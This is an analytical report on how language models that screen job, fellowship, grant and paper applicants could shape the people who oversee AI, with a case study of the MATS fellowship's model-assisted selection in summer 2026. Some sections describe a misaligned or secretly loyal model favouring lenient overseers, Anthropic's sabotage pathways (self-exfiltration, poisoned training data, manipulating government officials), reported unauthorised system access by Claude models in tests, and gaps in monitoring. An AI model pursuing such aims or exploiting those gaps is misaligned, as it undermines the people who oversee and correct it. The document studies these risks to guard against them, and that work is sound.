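# AI systems influencing the makeup of the workforce that oversees them

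## Who oversees AI systems and where models help choose them

Overseeing AI systems means testing them, studying how they behave, monitoring them in use and deciding what their makers may do with them. People do this work in AI companies, government institutes, universities and small non-profit groups. Language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read, write and grade documents, now help choose some of these people. Employers and fellowships use them to screen applicants, funders to assess proposals, and conferences to review papers. LLMs are also among the systems being overseen, and they could change who oversees them through a bias nobody intended, because the people who set up the model wanted a certain sort of candidate, or because the model pursued an aim of its own. Most experiments so far concern ordinary hiring and reviewing, so their results apply only by inference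 to the selection of people who oversee AI.

### The oversight workforce

The oversight workforce is the people who test, study, monitor, regulate or make decisions about AI systems, and those who train and fund them. It includes safety researchers and evaluators at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, staff at government institutes and regulators, outside auditors, academics, and grantmakers who fund work outside the companies.

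*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) defines oversight personnel more narrowly, as those who watch a system while it runs and step in when it goes wrong. It adopts four requirements for good oversight from earlier research: knowing enough about the system, having the power to intervene, keeping control of one's own actions, and having fitting intentions. On the last, it notes that in an extreme case an organisation might hire a malicious actor, who would then undermine safety from within. The same is true of the wider workforce, so oversight can fail without a computer being breached if the wrong people hold the posts.

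The group is small by any count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put technical AI safety, research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, at about 600 full-time posts worldwide, with another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its entries include 50 technical staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These figures are the compiler's guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader suggested that the true total might be 50% higher, or even double, because the revisions to earlier years had all gone upward. The AI Security Institute gives its own technical staff as more than 100, which also suggests an undercount. Even double the estimate, 1,200 researchers, would be few for the job, and the columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*,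 thought the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

The public bodies that oversee AI vary widely in strength. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and tests leading models before their release. Its American counterpart, a Commerce Department office known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the office had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Outside auditors depend on the companies they audit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests by the company itself or by vendors it picks.

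The importance of this small group's makeup became clear in November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so harms its own interests.

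Mills cites anonymous sources and gives no figure for "many". But if researchers have no technical method for controlling these models, as Mills also reported, no test result will settle the question for them. The answer depends on how particular people weigh incomplete evidence and whether executives listen. A staff made up mostly of people who think the problem can be fixed would probably weigh the evidence differently from a staff of people who don't. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a language model helped hire any of these researchers.

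### Three selection channels

A selection channel is a process that determines who enters the oversight workforce or advances in it. Three such channels now involve language models: hiring and fellowships, research grants, and peer review, in which other researchers judge papers submitted to a conference or journal. Decisions in each channel affect decisions in the others.

Hiring is the obvious one, and in this field fellowships stand in front of it. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. Organisations that cannot supervise must hire people who need little supervision, and they cannot afford to be wrong about them. So they look above all for direct experience of working with the candidate, or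 for a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust. MATS found that this evidence outweighs credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellowship produces exactly that: months of observation, and a mentor who can vouch for the result. (MATS runs a fellowship and has an interest in the finding, though the reasoning does not depend on who offers it.)

Evidence for this comes from where fellows work during and after their fellowships. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists Anthropic's Alignment Science team, the AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research among the hosts for its fellows. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group on AI policy, took 74 people into its full-time fellowship in 2025 and lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year. Of the 123 MATS alumni who answered a survey about what the programme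 had done for them, 32 named better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. The sample is small and successful alumni are more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of how fellowships help than of how often they do.

A single admissions round can also be large relative to the workforce. MATS planned for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026, equal to a fifth of the technical posts in the 2025 count. Fellows are trainees, not staff, but MATS estimates that about three quarters stay on for another six to twelve months.

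Peer review acts earlier and less directly. If the interviewees are right about references, an accepted paper seldom gets someone a job in this field by itself, but it helps them get the fellowship that leads to a reference. MATS (2026) analysed several rounds of its own selection and found that publication record was the most consistent signal in its review of applicants. A reviewer who rejects a student's first paper may therefore affect who gets a fellowship and, later, who joins an evaluation team.

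Funders decide through their grants whether entire groups exist. MATS has acknowledged that it could not run its coming programmes or keep essential staff without donations from three philanthropic funders: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Governments also fund research. The AI Security Institute, besides testing models, is putting more than £15 million into outside work. Grants also affect the other channels, because the groups that receive them write the papers, and their senior members go on to review other people's papers, advise funders and give references.

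Small biases can compound because the channels connect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that writing without help from AI lowers a person's chance of success by a tenth at each of three stages: a paper, a fellowship and a job. People who write this way would then reach the job at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the rate of everyone else, even though few people would notice the bias at any single stage. Real biases may not all run in the same direction.

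### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model used to score, rank or choose between texts or people. The operator writes a prompt containing an instruction, a rubric and the document to be judged. For a fellowship, the rubric might set a scale from 1 to 5 for research skill and describe what earns each score. The model returns text, typically some reasons and a number. Ordinary software then extracts the number, combines it with the scores for other qualities and sorts the applicants by their totals.

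In a second common set-up, the prompt contains two documents and the model picks the better one. The results from many pairs are combined into a ranking. Careful operators run each pair twice, once in each order, because a document's position can affect the choice.

The operator usually sets a cutoff score, which determines whom a scoring error hurts. Suppose a judge scores one style of writing half a point too high on a ten-point scale, and the cutoff is 7. Style makes no difference to applicants who deserve a 9 or a 4, but an applicant who deserves a 6.8 gets through only by writing in the favoured style. The more applicants there are near the cutoff, the more places the error decides, even if the judge's scores look accurate on average.

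How far people can correct such errors depends on the role the operator gives the model. A model that advises gives its score to a person who reads every application and can overrule it. A model that filters removes applications before any person sees them. A model that decides makes the final choice, and a person at most approves it. MATS combined two of these roles in its summer 2026 round, using a language model both to filter applicants and to advise the mentors who made the final choices.

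When a model filters applications, its rejections are final. People compare only the applicants who pass, so they can catch a weak applicant the model overrated but not a strong one it underrated. Because the rejected applicant never takes up the post, nobody finds out what the institution lost. A model's advice is easier to check because people also judge every application, and their verdicts can be compared with the model's. This check is useful only if reviewers form their own view rather than going along with the score.

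Researchers have looked for several easily confused biases in model judges. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate text it wrote above equally good text from people or other models. Label bias is a change in a judge's score for the same text caused by a statement of who or what wrote it. Pro-AI bias is a model's tendency to favour AI as a subject, a job or an investment.

A model judging an applicant's research statement could show three different biases. It shows self-preference, which experiments have found in several models, if it scores the statement higher because the same model drafted it. It shows label bias if it lowers the score once the applicant discloses AI help. It shows pro-AI bias if it ranks the statement above an equally good one on bridge engineering because the statement is about AI. A model can show any of these biases without having aims of its own, and correcting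 one may leave the others in place.

### Human gatekeepers select on outlook too

People who hire, fund and review judge on more than skill, often openly. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the fellowship's mentors grade their fellows on four scales, one of which is "mission alignment". The application form asks people to rank the risks from AI, and their answers are scored against a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the fifth whose answers came closest to the reference, and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of that gap arose in earlier rounds, where a language model did part of the grading, so the figures mix human and machine choices. But it was people who wanted to select on outlook, and a programme that trains safety researchers has a legitimate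 reason to want people who care about safety.

Gatekeepers also select on background, but they disagree about which background they want. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall within days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department thanked Burns and said it had decided to go another way. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that Burns lost the post after the White House realised that its new director had worked for Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute treats similar experience as a credential. It advertises that its chief technology officer led a team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google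 DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A model judge that marked down former company staff would therefore follow US practice but go against the UK's.

Companies may also select employees for their beliefs without anyone planning it. The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a simple mechanism. Suppose a plan carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and people's estimates of that chance vary widely. If a company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make the plan acceptable, its staff will sincerely, but mistakenly, approve of it. Interviewers don't have to ask about the risk, since a loose test such as "culture fit" could have the same effect.

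An OpenAI employee who commented on the essay agreed that selective hiring is real, but described something closer to self-selection. The employee wrote that people who take the risk of extinction seriously often refuse to join, that those who do join often leave because of the stress, and that the company has hardly ever dismissed anyone over such worries. This is one insider's guess, without data to support it. If it is right, much of the sorting at that company happens before any person or model reads an application, and a survey of its staff could not separate the effect of a screening model from the effect of who chose to apply. To isolate the model's effect, a researcher has to give the same applications to the model and to the people it would assist or replace, then compare their selections.

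## How a model could change who oversees it

A language model that screens applicants, proposals or papers could change the makeup of the oversight workforce in three ways. It could have a bias that nobody intended. Someone, such as its developer or the head of an institution, could plant a preference in it for a certain kind of overseer. Or it could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and favour people who would supervise it leniently or badly. All three could produce the same list of successful applicants, so nobody could tell from the list alone which of them had occurred.

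### What would have to be true

Whatever the cause of its bias, a model can change the makeup of a workforce only under certain conditions. It must have a role in the selection process, and its output must be able to change the result. Applications must contain something the model can detect that correlates with the trait it favours. Feedback must be weak, or someone will notice the bias and correct it. The bias must also persist through enough selection rounds and new model versions to affect the workforce rather than one cohort.

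The MATS fellowship's summer 2026 round already met most of these conditions. A model filtered the applicants, their answers about AI risk showed their outlook, and nobody could learn how rejected applicants would have performed. A model probably has less opportunity to influence hiring at companies and institutes, because hiring managers in this field rely heavily on having worked with a candidate.

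It is harder to judge whether a bias would persist from one model to the next. Developers replace their models every few months, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) warns that small changes in the last stage of training can alter how well a model's aims match its developer's. Findings about one model therefore do not automatically apply to its successor. Yet Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, argues for trusting the model partly because it closely resembles its predecessor in training and ability. A bias would probably survive a change of model if it came from shared training methods, but it might not if it were specific to one version.

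### Bias nobody intended

Unintended bias requires the least, because a model only has to score applicants higher for some feature that should not count, and neither its developer nor its user has to know. Anthropic has reported that in automated tests its models tended to show a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of rival developers. It called the evidence anecdotal and did not think the leaning amounted to a readiness to sabotage anyone. The observation was not about hiring, but such a leaning could affect how a model scores an applicant for an auditing job who has worked for one of these companies or criticised one.

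*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states even if no AI system seeks power. Institutions now serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and judgement to run. That dependence weakens as AI takes over the work. The paper suggests that firms may hand hiring over to AI, along with other business decisions such as investment and the choice of suppliers. It predicts that competition will speed this up, because firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind. A fellowship that receives more applications than its staff can read faces similar but milder pressure to hand selection over to AI.

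Their argument concerns whole societies, and hiring is only a passing example. It also gives no reason to expect that an accidental bias would favour lenient overseers. A model might just as easily prefer applicants who are very worried about AI, or applicants who write in a certain style, whatever their views. Oversight would still suffer if the bias kept out able people or produced teams whose members tended to miss the same things.

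### A planted preference

Someone can make a model favor certain applicants either through the instructions a user gives it or by building the preference into the model itself. Writing such instructions takes no technical skill, since a rubric that grades applicants on their outlook is enough. But whoever writes the instructions usually controls the hiring too, and could choose the people they want without the model. Using the model then makes hiring faster and perhaps makes it look neutral, but gives that person little additional power.

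A preference built into the model itself would matter more, because it could affect hiring at institutions that the person who planted it does not control. Suppose a regulator and two auditing firms all screen applicants with a model made by a company they oversee. A slight preference for applicants who trust that company would affect who inspects it. For this to happen, the preference would have to persist under each institution's own instructions without being noticed by the company's other staff or its customers.

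*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, describes a more extreme form that it calls secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of one person or a small group. The paper is about illegal seizures of power using AI far more capable than existed when it was published, and it sees the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger. As evidence that secret loyalty is workable, it cites "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

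Favouring certain job applicants takes much less ability than staging a coup, since a model only has to read an application and grade it. But it is doubtful whether anyone would risk engineering a model to do this. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), summarises its reasons: a culprit would struggle to get past the company's monitoring, and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that someone could introduce a flaw for one purpose and end up causing something much worse. The objection fits staffing well, because a company that wanted friendlier auditors would be acting for ordinary commercial reasons, with no wish to harm anyone.

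### A misaligned model

A misaligned model would need everything listed so far, plus an aim that would be easier to achieve with lenient or less able overseers. It would have to recognise that a particular screening task was relevant to that aim, then pursue the aim in one application after another, often with no memory of the others. Mentors' grades would probably soon expose a preference for weak candidates, but a preference for able candidates who trust AI systems would be harder to tell from the ordinary spread of opinion.

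Anthropic distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model pursues in many kinds of situations, from context-dependent ones, which appear only in a few. It found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals in Claude Opus 4.6, but considered its case against context-dependent goals somewhat weaker. Context-dependent goals are the relevant kind when a model screens applicants for AI safety jobs. The applications resemble one another, so a goal that appeared only in that setting would appear repeatedly.

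Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such conduct partly to a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. This is evidence that models can misbehave while pursuing a task, but not that any model has aims concerning its overseers. Institutions have already supplied much of what this version requires, but its central assumption, that a model has such aims, has no direct support.

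### A small penalty and a high cutoff

The same simple model describes the effect of all three versions. Suppose a judge gives each applicant

score = quality − b·x + noise

Quality is what the programme is meant to measure, and noise is random variation in the score. The marker x is 1 for people in the disfavoured group and 0 for everyone else, and b is the size of the penalty. Applicants who score above a cutoff pass. The disfavoured group could be people who write in a certain style, once worked for a certain company, or think AI training should stop.

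Take 2,000 applicants, half of them in each group, with the same spread of quality. Scores within each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the penalty is 0.2 standard deviations. The two curves overlap almost completely. If you picked one person at random from each group, the disfavoured one would still have the higher score 44% of the time, against 50% without the penalty. The effect on who passes depends on how selective the programme is:

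| Applicants who pass | Favoured, per 1,000 | Disfavoured, per 1,000 | Disfavoured share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 540 | 460 | 46% |
| Top 10% | 117 | 83 | 41% |
| Top 1% | 12.6 | 7.4 | 37% |

The gap widens because a bell curve thins out proportionally faster towards its end. When the top 10% pass, the cutoff lies about 1.19 standard deviations above the favoured group's average but 1.39 above the disfavoured group's, a level noticeably fewer people reach. At a higher cutoff, the same extra 0.2 excludes a larger fraction of those who would otherwise have passed. A bias that would hardly matter in a programme that takes half its applicants can therefore matter a good deal in one that takes a few in a hundred.

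The people admitted would be almost as good as before. In the 10% case, the penalty moves about 17 of the 200 places from one group to the other, and everyone who gains or loses a place was close to the cutoff. The average score of those admitted, leaving out the penalty, falls by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. A programme that judged its screening model by how well its fellows turned out would see nothing wrong. But if x marked a view about AI, the balance of opinion among the fellows would have shifted from even to roughly three to two.

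These figures assume that the two groups are equally good at the job and that everyone in the disfavoured group gets the same penalty. If members of one group were worse at the job, part of the gap would be deserved. The effect of the penalty b also depends on its size relative to the total spread of scores. An erratic judge widens that spread, which makes a penalty of fixed size matter less, but also chooses worse people overall.

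### The same model at several programmes

Someone rejected by one programme can usually try another. Shared bias, where many institutions make the same error because they use the same or similar models, makes trying again less likely to succeed. If a candidate has an 80% chance of rejection at each of three programmes and the programmes decide independently, all three will reject the candidate about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the programmes use the same model and always reach the same decision, the figure is 80%.

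With 100 such candidates, the programmes would make 60 offers on average in either case. About 49 people would get at least one offer if the programmes decided independently, compared with 20 people getting three each if they decided identically. If the programmes reached one common decision half the time and decided independently otherwise, about 34 people would get at least one offer.

The arithmetic overstates the harm in one respect, because nobody can accept three full-time places at once. When a candidate turns down a place, the programme offers it to the next person on its list, so some people who had no offer at first would get one. But if every programme's list is in the same order, the places still go to the next people on a single ranking, and someone ranked too low gains little by applying more widely.

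Human selectors are not independent either. Because this field relies so much on personal endorsements, a person without the right connections may already be rejected everywhere. A shared model would do additional harm only if its decisions were more alike than those of human selectors. Using several models might help, although models from different companies can still share a bias. Forethought similarly recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

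### From overseers back to models

People selected in one round make some of the choices in later rounds. Suppose a model screens applications to a fellowship and marks down people who favour strict limits on AI. The applicants it lets through get jobs testing models, reviewing papers and advising funders. Years later, they help decide whether a new model is safe to release, which model should screen applications to the fellowship, and what the fellowship's rubric should reward. If they see less need for caution than the people they replaced, they may approve a model with the same leaning and give it more of the work.

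If the penalty stayed constant, the disfavoured group's share of the workforce would fall and then level off. Suppose the workforce starts evenly split between the two groups, a fifth of the staff leave each year, and their replacements come through the 10% cutoff in the example. The disfavoured share falls from 50% to about 48% after one year and 44% after five, then settles towards 41%. It keeps falling only if the changing workforce makes the next round worse, for instance by tolerating a larger penalty or by discouraging people in the minority from applying. Doubling the penalty to 0.4 would cut the disfavoured share of new entrants to about 33%.

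Forethought describes a loop that could run much faster than one that works through hiring, because it runs through models alone. In this scenario, a chief executive orders an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successors, and no other human has to know. A loop that runs through hiring takes years because fellows need time to become people who approve releases, and by then the model that screened them will be long out of use. A misaligned model would benefit from such a slow loop only if its aims extended to its successors. That is a lot to assume, though Anthropic does examine whether a model might plant flaws in code or training data to help later models.

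People also change their minds. Reported doubts among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that whatever outlook those companies hired for did not last in everyone.

### Is hiring too visible?

Hiring may seem a poor way for an AI system to gain power over an organisation. Colleagues, boards and journalists notice who gets an important job, as the press coverage of Collin Burns's replacement at CAISI showed, and companies are unlikely to let software appoint senior staff while people still run the board. An AI system might gain more influence through routine decisions that few people watch, such as which suppliers to use or which customers to turn away.

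This seems right for senior posts, but it is much less convincing for the early rounds of a fellowship, where a model may reject most of the applicants without anyone reading their applications. Everyone can see who is finally chosen, but not which applicants were left off the shortlist.

How much of an early bias remains depends on what people do afterwards. In the example, if the model passes 200 of the 2,000 applicants, a panel might then choose 20 of them. If the panel judges the same qualities perfectly and ignores the model's scores, the bias disappears, because the 20 best applicants pass the filter easily whichever group they belong to. If the panel's choice has nothing to do with those qualities, the disfavoured group gets about 41% of the places. Real panels fall between these extremes, and the result depends partly on how closely they follow the model's advice. If the filter passed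 only 25 people for 20 places, even an excellent panel could correct little of the bias.

Given this objection, a model is unlikely to pick the head of a regulator, but it may affect which graduates get the training and references that lead to such a job years later.

### What developers' risk reports cover

Anthropic has published several reports on how its own models might cause serious harm without being told to. Its February report defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. This definition is broad enough to include a model skewing the shortlist for a safety team. The report describes eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, but none is about choosing people.

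In two of the pathways, a model might undermine safety research through many small failures or a few well-chosen ones. In two others, it might help later models by leaving flaws in code or poisoning their training data. It might also copy itself to an outside server, or run without supervision on Anthropic's own machines. In the remaining pathways, it might carry out sabotage at other AI developers or manipulate decisions in major governments.

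The government pathway comes closest to a model changing who oversees it. In this pathway, a model shapes the information that reaches important officials and so steers what they do. A hiring shortlist for a national AI institute is one example of such information. Anthropic thought a model would have to do this often, and with moderate skill, to have much effect. It rated its own ability to monitor such use as weak. It was reassured mainly because it found no consistent goals that would motivate the behaviour, and to a lesser extent because governments adopt new technology cautiously.

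A short passage headed "Other pathways" covers everything else. Anthropic concedes there that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks. It claims only that the listed pathways, together with others that share their risk factors and mitigations, account for the vast majority of the risk. Neither this passage nor the matching one in Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, mentions hiring, grants or peer review.

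Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* keeps the same eight pathways, and none of their titles mentions personnel. It now argues separately that this threat modelling is sufficient. As the LessWrong post explains, Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts: misalignment that arises by itself and acts through a listed pathway, misalignment that arises by itself and acts through an unlisted one, and misalignment that someone engineered. A misaligned model that skewed a fellowship's admissions would probably fall under the second part, or under the third if someone had planted that preference in it. Most unintended bias would fall under none of them because the August threat model, as Mowshowitz reads it, leaves out honest mistakes.

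Both commentators doubt that the list is sufficient. The LessWrong post calls the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of pathways and found these. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but points out that being prepared for eight known threats is little evidence of being prepared for a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample of future surprises only if Anthropic had not prepared for them specifically. Anthropic has also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, for reasons unrelated to hiring.

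The August report has received limited outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could test Anthropic's reasoning but had little chance to search the company's records for a pathway it had missed.

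Anthropic's general claim covers staffing only if similar mitigations would work there, and many would not. Code review and checks on training data would not catch a model skewing a shortlist of applicants. In February, the company's automatic monitors did not cover use by outside customers, which would include a fellowship or regulator. Anthropic also expects to undo most damage from sabotaged research if it catches the problem reasonably quickly, but a rejected applicant may have taken another job by then. For staffing, the claim therefore rests mostly on the finding that Anthropic's models have no goals that would lead them to interfere.

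Staffing also affects the defences against the pathways on the list. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, automated monitors flag worrying behaviour inside Anthropic and pass the most serious cases to researchers, who examine about 50 a week by hand. If a biased selection process left that team less capable or less suspicious, Anthropic would be worse at catching several kinds of sabotage.

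## An AI safety fellowship that screens applicants with a language model

The summer 2026 round of the MATS fellowship is an unusually well-documented case of a language model helping to choose people who may later oversee AI. In a job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), MATS describes the fellowship as one of the largest talent pipelines in AI safety and says it takes about 300 fellows a year. According to MATS, 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field.

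### Where the figures come from

The figures on the model's role in the round come from an analysis of MATS selection dated 10 May 2026. It names no author and is hosted outside MATS's web domain. Whoever wrote it had access to individual application records, mentors' ratings and plans for the next round, so it probably came from inside the programme. Its 31 short studies were meant to improve the autumn round. Some of their written conclusions contradict their own tables, and in those cases the tables are more reliable. The technical notes mention a file called CLAUDE.md, the name Anthropic's coding assistant uses for its standing instructions, so a language model probably did some of this work too.

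MATS's own pages give much less detail. In a January post, MATS (2026) told applicants to expect reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. For the later winter 2027 round, MATS describes a general application, central evaluations and a review by mentors. Neither account mentions a language model grading applicants.

These sources also don't identify the model. The analysis calls it "the LLM" throughout. MATS's *Program Manager* (2025), an earlier job advertisement, was for a role that included building "scalable applicant assessments" and listed skill with Claude Code or Cursor as a plus, but those are programming tools and don't indicate which model read the applications. The omission matters because some of that summer's hosts, such as Anthropic's Alignment Science team, study leading models, so if one of those models did the screening, it helped choose the people who would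 study it.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

At the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation, chose research tracks and ranked a set of risks from AI. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It also gave advisory assessments of how well each applicant suited particular streams, which are research groups led by one or more mentors. At the second stage, the model graded applicants' materials against rubrics, and a formula combined the grades into a composite score. MATS planned to send roughly the top 600 applicants to the third stage, where applicants chose streams and mentors ranked the people they wanted.

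MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the actual numbers:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the model's first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 40% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 24% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

The third stage was larger than planned. Another part of the analysis counts 1,059 people who chose streams at that stage, but the analysis does not explain why the two figures differ.

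The first screen removed 212 applicants. The second stage, which used the composite, removed 1,187, almost twice as many as the mentors rejected at the third. Together, the two stages that relied on a model's grades eliminated 64% of all applicants.

For the empirical track, which covers hands-on experiments with AI systems and drew 1,683 of the applicants, the formula was:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

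technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The composite runs from 0 to 4. Relevance is 1 for experience that directly matches the applicant's chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. An applicant with a 3 for every skill would score 3.0 with directly relevant experience but only 2.4 with distant experience. That 0.6 difference is almost as large as the gap between the average applicant who reached the third stage (2.46) and the average one who did not (1.78), so a single judgement about relevance could decide whether an applicant reaches that stage.

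People chose these weights by judgement. When MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* fitted weights to the mentors' actual choices among 480 applicants, machine-learning engineering got a weight of zero and mathematics got more than three times its original weight. Giving all five skills equal weight would have predicted the mentors' choices just as well as the official formula. So a programme can favour engineers over mathematicians even if the model's grades are unbiased, because the people who write the formula decide how much each grade counts.

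### Advice that nearly always favoured the applicant

The model's advice about streams had four levels, from "strong advance" to "strong reject", and mentors saw it before making their own choices. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the two for 9,143 pairs, each consisting of one applicant and one stream to which that person applied:

| Model's advice | Pairs | Pairs in which the stream ranked the applicant | Ranking rate |
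|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Streams ranked the applicant in 257 pairs, and the model's recommendation had been "advance" in 251 of them (97.7%). But its recommendation was "advance" in 91% of all pairs, so the same number of "advance" recommendations assigned at random would have covered about 91% of the pairs that mentors chose. The model's low rate of missing good candidates, presented in the analysis as a strength, is therefore largely a result of passing nearly everyone.

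Mentors ranked applicants the model rated "strong advance" nearly three times as often as those it rated "lean advance", and about eight times as often as those it rated "lean reject". If the model had rejected applicants at random, mentors would have ranked about 23 of the 803 it rejected, but they ranked six. The model's advice and the mentors' choices agreed more than chance would explain, though some mentors may simply have followed the advice.

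The rejections were also spread very unevenly across the 46 streams. One stream had 242 of them and seven had none. In another stream, mentors ranked three of the 11 people the model had advised against (27%) but only 14% of those it had recommended. Eleven people are too few to prove much, but those three make up half of all the cases in which mentors picked someone against the model's advice. The model's criteria evidently did not suit that stream.

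### The applicants nobody followed up

The table contains only applicants who got as far as choosing streams. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an institution never observes the quality of the candidates it rejects.

On the empirical track, 892 people failed the second stage and got no second chance. Mentors ranked none of them, but this doesn't show that the composite screened out the right people. Hardly any of the 892 ever came before a mentor, so the result would have been the same if the composite had been a random number.

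Some applicants who missed the cut reached the third stage by other routes, and they offer a glimpse of what the composite overlooked. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three such groups:

- The model's own advice about streams brought 118 people back in. Mentors ranked 13 of them, or 11%, compared with 19% of everyone on the track who reached the third stage.
- Another 14 got through because they had scored in the top tenth on a coding test. Mentors ranked five.
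- A further 14 had trained with one of the programme's mentors. Eight of them earned a ranking, about the same rate as the five out of nine trainees who had passed the second stage normally. That mentor ran a separate selection process, which probably explains most of these results.

Everyone in these groups had something else in their favour, so their success rates do not apply to the other 892 applicants. But the mentors clearly wanted some people whom the composite had ruled out. If they would have wanted even one in fifty of the 892, that would be about 18 people, in a round that made 126 offers.

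The analysis does not always account for this problem. It cites the 14 trainees' low composites as grounds for concluding that the composite "correctly" placed them below the bar, which tests the score against itself. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* proposes a hard cutoff between the 30th and 40th percentile of the third-stage pool, because applicants below it supposedly almost never succeed. In its own table, the lowest three tenths contain 173 people, and mentors ranked 32 of them, a quarter of everyone ranked in that sample. A cutoff there would have removed all 32, and the next round's records would then have shown no successes below the cutoff.

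MATS encourages rejected applicants to apply again. In this round, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, mainly because more of the returning applicants passed the early stages. They may have improved, or they may have been stronger applicants to begin with. Someone the model underrates for a lasting reason, such as writing style, would face a similar screen each time.

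### How well the score predicts good fellows

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite score across the empirical track. AUC is the chance that a score places a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.82 is good, but it is partly circular because the composite determined which candidates could reach the mentors, and the calculation counts everyone the composite kept out as unsuccessful.

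If the composite had been a random number, the 791 applicants with the highest numbers had gone through, and mentors had drawn 147 of them by lot (the track's real totals), the AUC would still have been about 0.79, because everybody in the lower half would have failed automatically. The real cutoff was not strict, since 16% of the lowest-scoring fifth still reached the third stage, so circularity accounts for less of the actual 0.82. Among the 791 who reached the third stage, the AUC was 0.68, which the analysis rightly treats as the fairer measure. The composite distinguished the applicants mentors chose from the others better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

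Mentors' choices are themselves only predictions of how well applicants will do. Some applicants also took a work test designed by Anthropic, and MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found almost no correlation between their results and their composite scores (0.05, with a plausible range from −0.17 to 0.26). But only 87 people took the test, all of whom had already passed a highly selective screening, and differences among such similar people are hard to detect.

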